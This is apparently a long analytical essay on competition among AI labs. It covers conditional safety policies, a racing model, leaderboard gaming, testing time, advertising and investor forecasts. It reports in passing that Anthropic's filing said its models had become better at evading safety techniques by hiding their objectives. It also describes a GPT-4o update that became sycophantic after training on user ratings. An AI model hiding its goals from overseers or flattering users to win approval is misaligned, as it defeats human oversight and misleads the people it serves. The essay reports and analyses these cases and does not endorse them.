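OpenAI's trigger is narrower than the one in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which would have let Anthropic act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to wait until the rival has released something.

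The fourth condition limits how far a lab can cut its safeguards, but only relative to the least careful lab. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 10, 8 and 3. If the first two have OpenAI's clause, both can drop to just above 3 but no lower, so the third lab's score sets the minimum for the other two.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous system is available, each further system may add little risk, and every lab can make that argument about its own system. Williams and Freund feared that this reasoning would tempt Anthropic under its old exception. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the public acknowledgment is the only condition outsiders could easily check.

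Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended certain safeguards industry-wide and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That is close to the division Anthropic made a year later. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, is less directly tied to competitors. Its test is whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model might pass more easily if a rival's model with the same abilities were already available.

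No lab appears to have formally invoked a clause that lets it lower its safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce such a move and does not seem to have done so. Anthropic replaced its exception in February 2026 instead of using it. Competition may still have weakened safeguards, because a lab can save time without changing its policy, for instance by shortening its tests before a release.

### Who moved first

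If labs were copying each other's cuts, the dates should show one lab weakening its policy and others following.

| Date | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows itself to lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Warns that some safeguards may depend on what other developers do |
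| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the implied promise to pause and adopts Appendix A |

The order in which labs changed their policies is consistent with imitation. Within six months, three leading labs made their safeguards conditional on what rivals do, and Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for caution, went first. Williams and Freund note that many companies had modeled their policies on Anthropic's, and they worried that others would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own.

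But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited a particular cut by the other as its reason. All three labs faced the same market and the same lack of regulation, which could have led them to similar clauses independently. The gaps were only two to six months, so a lab may also have started drafting before its rival published anything. The dates do rule out that Anthropic broadened its exception in 2024 because OpenAI had already done so, but they aren't enough to establish that any lab's change caused another's.

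The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 reported that four labs had weakened their commitments to pause. For earlier editions of the index, a panel of outside experts graded companies on their published policies, other public evidence and answers to a questionnaire. Experts can identify a weaker promise this way, but not the reason for it. The institute also has a strong interest in such commitments, since it organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anyone can check its count by comparing two versions of a policy, but whether the new wording is weaker can be a matter of judgment. Anthropic, for example, described its rewrite as a more realistic policy with more transparency.

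The evidence that labs copied each other is better for the period when policies were getting stronger. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had done so by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped for such a race to the top. However, publishing a framework took fairly little effort, and the promises that labs later made conditional were the more demanding ones.

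### Whether an audience rewarded the cuts

Outbidding would require users, investors, researchers or government buyers to favor a lab because it had weakened a safety promise. The people who followed Anthropic's policy most closely seem instead to have viewed the lab less favorably for weakening it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also criticized OpenAI's reading of its own framework, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky had expected some people to be upset. Williams and Freund found that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

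Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice. He says Anthropic asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, and that other companies then nearly always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is even partly right, a lab that drops a safeguard risks losing recruits.

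Most users, by contrast, probably never noticed the clauses, so an exception in a footnote is unlikely to have won them over. Investors and government buyers read more carefully, and Anthropic published version 3.0 during a contract dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. But a promise to pause development would have mattered little to that dispute.

The way the labs presented their changes also fits poorly with outbidding. A militant group that escalates to win supporters wants them to know about it, but neither lab treated its weaker promise as a selling point. Anthropic described its cut as a response to a problem it regretted, and recommended that third parties govern all frontier developers. OpenAI presented its update as a set of stronger and clearer requirements.

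Audiences may still have rewarded the cuts indirectly, since customers and investors like better models and a lab that never has to pause can deliver them sooner. But this is the pattern of a race to the bottom, because they would be rewarding speed and would presumably have been just as happy with an equally fast lab that kept its safeguards.

### A race without an audience

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how such a race could endanger everyone in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

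capability − safety level

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by d and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which would give it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays when the first amount is larger, which happens when s is greater than d ÷ e. The leader can therefore stay ahead only by choosing

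safety level = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Lead of 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |

The model doesn't include users, investors or voters. Teams cut safety only because a rival might otherwise finish first. Adding teams usually leads them to cut more, because it narrows the average gap between the top two. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from some range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

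The result explains why Anthropic promised to delay when it has a clear lead, and why the promise no longer applies once it loses that lead. A lab that cares only about avoiding disaster has an enmity of 0, so if it is behind, it never gains by overtaking a more careful leader. If it is ahead of a careless rival, it may have to lower its safety to stay ahead, but never to the rival's level, because its lead lets it be safer by that margin and still win. OpenAI's fourth condition sets the same kind of limit. A lab that cut its safeguards below a rival's could not justify the cut as a way to keep the more careful lab ahead.

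Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which complicates the case for transparency. Appendix A works only if Anthropic knows how close its competitors are and how careful they are. In the model, the first kind of information makes the race more dangerous. The model does not cover what would happen if teams could prove to each other how careful they are and make promises on that basis.

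The model exaggerates some things. Real labs release many AI systems instead of running a single race with one winner, and some safeguards take little time. A lab may also lose customers after an accident that falls far short of a catastrophe. Even so, the model fits these policy changes better than outbidding does. Anthropic gave fear of falling behind as its reason, and OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a less protected system. There is no good evidence in either case that an audience wanted the weaker promise.

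### What the law takes out of competition

When a rule binds every lab, none of them can gain by dropping the safeguard it requires. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has set such rules for some parts of safety policy since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish reports on new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also calls for a safety framework and a report on each covered model.

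OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risks are above acceptable levels, and the framework makes no exception for when a competitor is careless. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

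Legal rules can make a lab cover a risk that it has removed from its voluntary policy. In April 2025, OpenAI took persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Its legal framework still covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, because the EU code lists manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation in that framework exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

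But these laws mostly regulate procedure. Neither requires a lab to pause at a particular level of capability, and both leave labs wide discretion over how much risk is acceptable. A lab can weaken its framework and still comply with California's law, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Competition can therefore still lead labs to weaken the promise to pause, the most expensive commitment in these policies. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, so it can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its account of how it complies with the law.

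## Competing for users: benchmark scores, release speed and advertising

Few users read safety policies, but many notice how a chatbot answers, how good a new model is and whether they see ads. Labs and outside firms measure how users respond to these, so competition for users gives better evidence on whether an audience rewards escalation.

### How user votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks athletes and video game players. Beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. On the site's scale,

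chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it is partly due to luck. A lab can exploit this by testing many versions of a model anonymously and publishing only the one with the highest score. If the typical error in a score is 10 points, the highest score among 10 identical versions will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 will be about 20 points too high.

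Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, or 43 including the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March, the startup Reka had one, and university labs had none. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

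*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured the advantage of publishing only the best of several scores by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena, as the site was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a lab that publishes only its best score still benefits from random variation within that margin.

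The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 versions raised it by about 50. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink toward zero as new users voted. If LMArena is right, luck can move a model up a few places where scores are close, but it can't put a mediocre model in first place.

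A lab has more to gain if its versions differ, because it can then learn what voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test meant to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result is weak evidence about human votes because an AI judge scores ArenaHard.

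The lead has sometimes changed within days. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it with another version the next day. Singh and colleagues infer that labs were testing several versions at once, because they could not develop a new model that quickly.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

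LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, then ranked the public version. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. It ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

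Meta had labeled its entry experimental, and the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a drop from second place to 32nd, so tailoring the model to voters' tastes probably explains most of it.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, a lab that gives visitors early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. When a lab releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

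But labs may still test several versions, and Arena shares the results of anonymous tests only with the lab concerned. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each lab to, for example, three private versions at a time. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't stop a lab from using private tests to learn what voters like. Willison had warned that letting labs discard their low scores encourages them to game the ranking.

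### Claims that outsiders can check

A leaderboard score depends on who votes and which version they see. Some larger claims are much easier to verify. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of efficient computation. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026 along with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Anyone can run Lean to check the proof without relying on OpenAI's word.

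Choosing what to publish also does less damage here. If a lab tries 100 problems and publishes only the three proofs that worked, all three are still correct, whereas the best of 27 leaderboard scores is probably too high. Readers may still overestimate how often the model succeeds. Checking proofs also doesn't show what the model costs to run or how well it does other work, so labs can still exaggerate about those. They can exaggerate even more in forecasts of future AI, which nobody can check yet.

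### Testing time and missing safety reports

A lab can also compete by releasing models sooner. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess the risks of its models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023.

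OpenAI responded that it still prioritized safety and used automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Automation could shorten testing without weakening it, but it would not explain why, according to some of the company's researchers, OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. City AM links the cut to competition from Google, Meta and xAI in general, not to any particular release.

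Late or missing safety reports are easier to establish. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other labs pledged to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the best then available. In Seoul in May 2024, Google again promised to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks.

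Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", although anyone could use the model for free. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. Three weeks after the release, it published a six-page report, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Google published a longer report in late June.

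That August, PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the AI race, published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In its statement, Google said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model, but did not say when.

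OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also pointed to its 2023 statement that it would prioritize safety testing for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House pledge had the same limit, so OpenAI's reply has some basis. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models.

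Google made a large claim for its model and delayed the report. OpenAI avoided a report by making a smaller claim, whereas outbidding predicts larger ones. Both decisions fit a race to the bottom better, because they saved the labs time and neither lab had any reason to advertise them.

OpenAI went back to publishing safety reports after GPT-4.1. It published a detailed one, which it calls a system card, for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By the main launches of 2026, California's SB 53 was in force, so a lab that skipped a report risked breaking the law as well as a pledge. But the law sets no minimum testing time, so competition can still shorten the tests behind a report that is published on time.

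### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

Few users would notice a missing report, so these cases are weak evidence of how users react to less caution. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a more direct test because the company tried new versions on real users before choosing one.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update went wrong. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the score that had kept the model from being sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users.

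OpenAI then gave candidate versions to small groups of users and compared the results, a method called A/B testing. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four told them that users preferred the answers of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH had "felt off" to the team. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

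OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

Some experts had doubts about HH, but users liked it, and OpenAI says it released the version because of those positive signals. The rollout finished on April 25, and users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It later called the release "the wrong call". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged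 that the restored version was also too flattering.

The A/B test is good evidence that users rewarded the more flattering version, since it compared how people behaved with different versions at the same time. The complaints are weaker evidence that users in general turned against it, because they came from the most vocal users and many others may have kept enjoying the flattery. Users were responding to the answers they saw, not to OpenAI's decision to overrule its experts, which they could not have known about. OpenAI had to withdraw HH within days, so a lab that follows short-term preferences can misjudge what its audience will accept.

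No particular rival's move appears to have prompted the April update. Competition played a clearer part that October, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was safer but struck some users as cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

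In the same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. The timing suggests that competition influenced the decision, but Altman attributed it to OpenAI having been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

### Anthropic's promise not to run ads

In early 2026, Anthropic used an unpopular move by OpenAI to promote its own restraint. OpenAI confirmed on January 16 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. On February 4, according to PPC Land, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and launched a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the campaign's slogan, "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude." On February 9, the day after the game, OpenAI began testing ads with US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans.

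Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would give the company a reason to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they return. For example, if a user has trouble sleeping, an ad-funded assistant has to consider whether there is something to sell. The GPT-4o update supports the worry about return rates, but it also shows that a lab can have this incentive without ads. OpenAI was tracking how often users came back well before it introduced ads.

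OpenAI defends ads as a way to pay for free access. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that ads will not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics.

Anthropic's promise was not an especially costly signal. The company earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gave up less than OpenAI would have. It also left itself room to change course, promising only to be open about its reasons. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) indicates what ads can be worth to a lab with a much larger audience. The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from sales around Cyber Monday, so a full year may bring in less.

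The campaign increased Claude's daily users. They rose 11% after the Super Bowl, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini, according to findings from the French bank BNP Paribas reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* notes that those rivals also advertised at the game, so having an ad there does not by itself explain Claude's larger gain.

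ChatGPT probably still gained more daily users than Claude. Claude's 11% rise would have added more people than ChatGPT's 2.7% rise only if Claude had at least about a quarter as many daily users to begin with, and it almost certainly had fewer. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimated that Claude was heading for about 5 million downloads in February, while ChatGPT had 56 million in January. The BNP Paribas figures also can't separate the appeal of the promise from the effect of showing a little-known brand to 125 million viewers, and they predate the further download gains that followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

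There is also little sign that ads drove users away from ChatGPT. In March 2026 OpenAI reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the ads. This is weak evidence, because PPC Land found signs that OpenAI was showing ads to far fewer people than were eligible. Later figures are more informative. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the test began, according to a report cited by Search Engine Journal. By October 21 it had more than 1.2 billion, and OpenAI was extending ads to 89 countries, as it announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT kept growing after ads were introduced, though it might have grown faster without them.

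A race to the top would also require rivals to copy Anthropic's promise. OpenAI kept expanding its ads. Google was keeping ads out of its Gemini assistant in February, but it had already disputed reports that it planned to add them in December, before Anthropic's promise.

### How far the cases fit outbidding

The table applies the four questions to each case.

| Case | Same audience? | Did a rival move first? | Escalation? | Reward? |
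|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard scores | Yes, the same voters judge every lab | Probably, since labs retook the lead within days | Yes, at least for Llama 4 | Votes, but no evidence of new customers |
| Short testing and missing reports | Probably | Only general competition | Yes for reports; testing time rests on press accounts | No evidence |
| GPT-4o update | Probably | Not shown for April | Partly, because OpenAI went against its own guidelines | Yes in tests, but complaints after release |
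| Ad-free promise | Yes, Anthropic aimed its campaign at ChatGPT | Yes, 19 days earlier | No, it was restraint | Yes, but small and short-lived in the data |

The Llama 4 case comes closest to outbidding, because Meta presented a higher score than its public model could earn on a ranking that all its main rivals were trying to top. Voters did not know which lab's model they were choosing, so the audience Meta stood to win was the people who later read the ranking, including developers deciding which model to build on. Vote counts can't show whether any of them switched to Llama.

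## Competing for investors: forecasts, valuations and share offerings

Investors in an AI lab pay mostly for models that nobody has built yet, so they rely more than users do on what the lab's leaders say about the future.

A private lab raises money in rounds by selling new shares to venture capital firms, investment funds, and chip and cloud companies. The price per share implies a value for the whole lab. In May 2026, a group led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital invested $65 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A lab can also sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump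 in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI will probably follow in 2027, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026).

### Why forecasts affect the price

An investor's estimate of what a lab is worth might look like this in its simplest form:

value today = chance of success × payoff ÷ (1 + r)^years

Here r is the yearly return the investor demands, and "years" is the wait for the payoff. If r is 20%, cutting the wait from five years to two raises the value today by about 73%. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% doubles it. Investors can't observe the wait or the chance of success, and the people who know most about them run the lab and want investors' money.

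However, a forecast that powerful AI is close makes every lab look more valuable. It may draw money into AI from other industries without taking any from a rival. To win investors away from a rival, a lab has to claim that it will build powerful AI first or earn more. In December 2025, for example, Amodei said he thought Anthropic could overtake OpenAI as the largest AI company by revenue (Fortune, 2026).

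### Forecasts beside funding rounds

The table lists forecasts by OpenAI and Anthropic alongside their main fundraising. Most come from essays and talks by Altman and Amodei, and the rest come from Anthropic's share filing and a document it sent to the White House in March 2025. "Powerful AI" is Amodei's term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

| Date | Forecast | Funding |
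|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman: OpenAI is confident it knows how to build artificial general intelligence | |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Anthropic: $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation. OpenAI: up to $40 billion at $300 billion |
| June 2025 | Altman: "the takeoff has started" | |
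| September 2025 | | Anthropic: $13 billion at $183 billion |
| October 2025 | Altman: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI: staff sell shares at a $500 billion valuation |
| January 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI could be one to two years away | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic: $30 billion at $380 billion. OpenAI: $110 billion at $730 billion before the new money |
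| May 2026 | | Anthropic: $65 billion at $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: AI may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerating progress | Anthropic: $81.3 billion in its IPO |

Amodei's forecast for powerful AI moved later, whereas outbidding between labs should bring predicted dates closer. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026. By January 2026 his earliest date was 2027, even though Anthropic was about to raise money at six times its March 2025 valuation. Altman's forecasts became more specific, which made them easier to prove wrong, and he said that OpenAI might totally fail to meet the goals he set in October 2025.

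Neither man presented these forecasts as answers to the other's. Several followed real advances. Altman's January 2025 essay came about two weeks after OpenAI announced large gains in mathematics and programming with its o3 model, and Amodei's prediction about code came two weeks after Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code. But labs release models so often that almost any forecast will come within a few weeks of an advance, so the timing is weak evidence that the advances prompted the forecasts.

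The valuations follow sales more closely than they follow forecasts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose more than eightfold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its valuation rose about fivefold between the September 2025 and May 2026 rounds. Investors therefore went from paying about 33 times annualized sales for the current quarter to paying about 21 times. Investors who pay 21 times sales still expect enormous growth, but they did not need ever bolder forecasts to justify paying more.

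### How accurate the forecasts were

Critics often accuse lab leaders of hype. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) wrote that AI is real but that "the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is" vaporware, a product that a company advertises but never delivers. He complained that the industry benefits from using one name for everyday software, the most advanced models, and systems that are still fictitious.

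A month later, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

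Some of the forecasts were far too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would need until about 2054 to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

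Amodei's claim about overtaking OpenAI also held up, since Todd treats Anthropic as the largest AI company in September 2026, with revenue of about $65 billion a year. Amodei's prediction about code is harder to assess. Even allowing 18 months instead of six, AI should have been writing 90% of code by September 2026, but Anthropic's October filing describes the share of its own code that its models write only as "large and growing".

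These results weaken the charge that lab leaders inflated their claims, but they do not show that the leaders were trying to be accurate. Someone who always exaggerates will look well calibrated when progress is faster than everyone else expected. It was reasonable to discount the leaders' forecasts because they had an incentive to exaggerate, but doing so may have led many people to expect too little progress.

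Eighteen months is also a short period for testing forecasts. One surprise, the faster trend that began in 2024, made many of the forecasts wrong in the same direction, so they are not independent. If progress had slowed instead, the ranking might have been reversed. Todd could score only what was due by late 2026, mostly benchmarks, revenue and research results. The claims that matter most to a long-term investor are about later years, and Karpf's complaint is mainly about those. On the wider economy, most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's verdict also covers company leaders as a group, so it can't show whether one lab exaggerated more than another to attract money.

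### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares on October 26, 2026. About 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Most companies warn about competition and the economy, but Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

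Critics still thought Anthropic had said too little. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and downplaying both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

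If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic presented its safety promises to investors as less expensive than it had led other audiences to believe. That would be close to outbidding, because Anthropic would be playing down its restraint to win support. But Anthropic had already said in February, in the third version of its safety policy, that it would not make the most demanding safeguards unconditional. Investors were hearing a position that Anthropic had adopted before it was selling shares to the public.

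Delaying a model could be expensive for Anthropic. According to Rijo, the company has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It owes much of that money whether or not a model comes out on time. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so postponing similar growth by three months would cost it about that much in sales. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, to find out whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering.

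### Who can overrule shareholders

Shareholders who dislike a delay can do little about it by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three barriers:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.
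- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The founders have 501 votes for every 499 held by all other shareholders combined, so they win even if everyone else opposes them.

These barriers protect the founders' decisions, whether or not those decisions are cautious. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma found that to enforce the trust's terms in court, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, that stake would cost on the order of $100 billion. It would therefore be as hard for shareholders who bought in because of the safety promises to enforce them as for shareholders who want faster growth to remove them.

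Founder control prevents investors from applying pressure through votes, but they can still sell their shares. With commitments this large, Anthropic cannot ignore its share price, because a fall would shrink employees' wealth and make it more expensive to raise the money it needs for computing.

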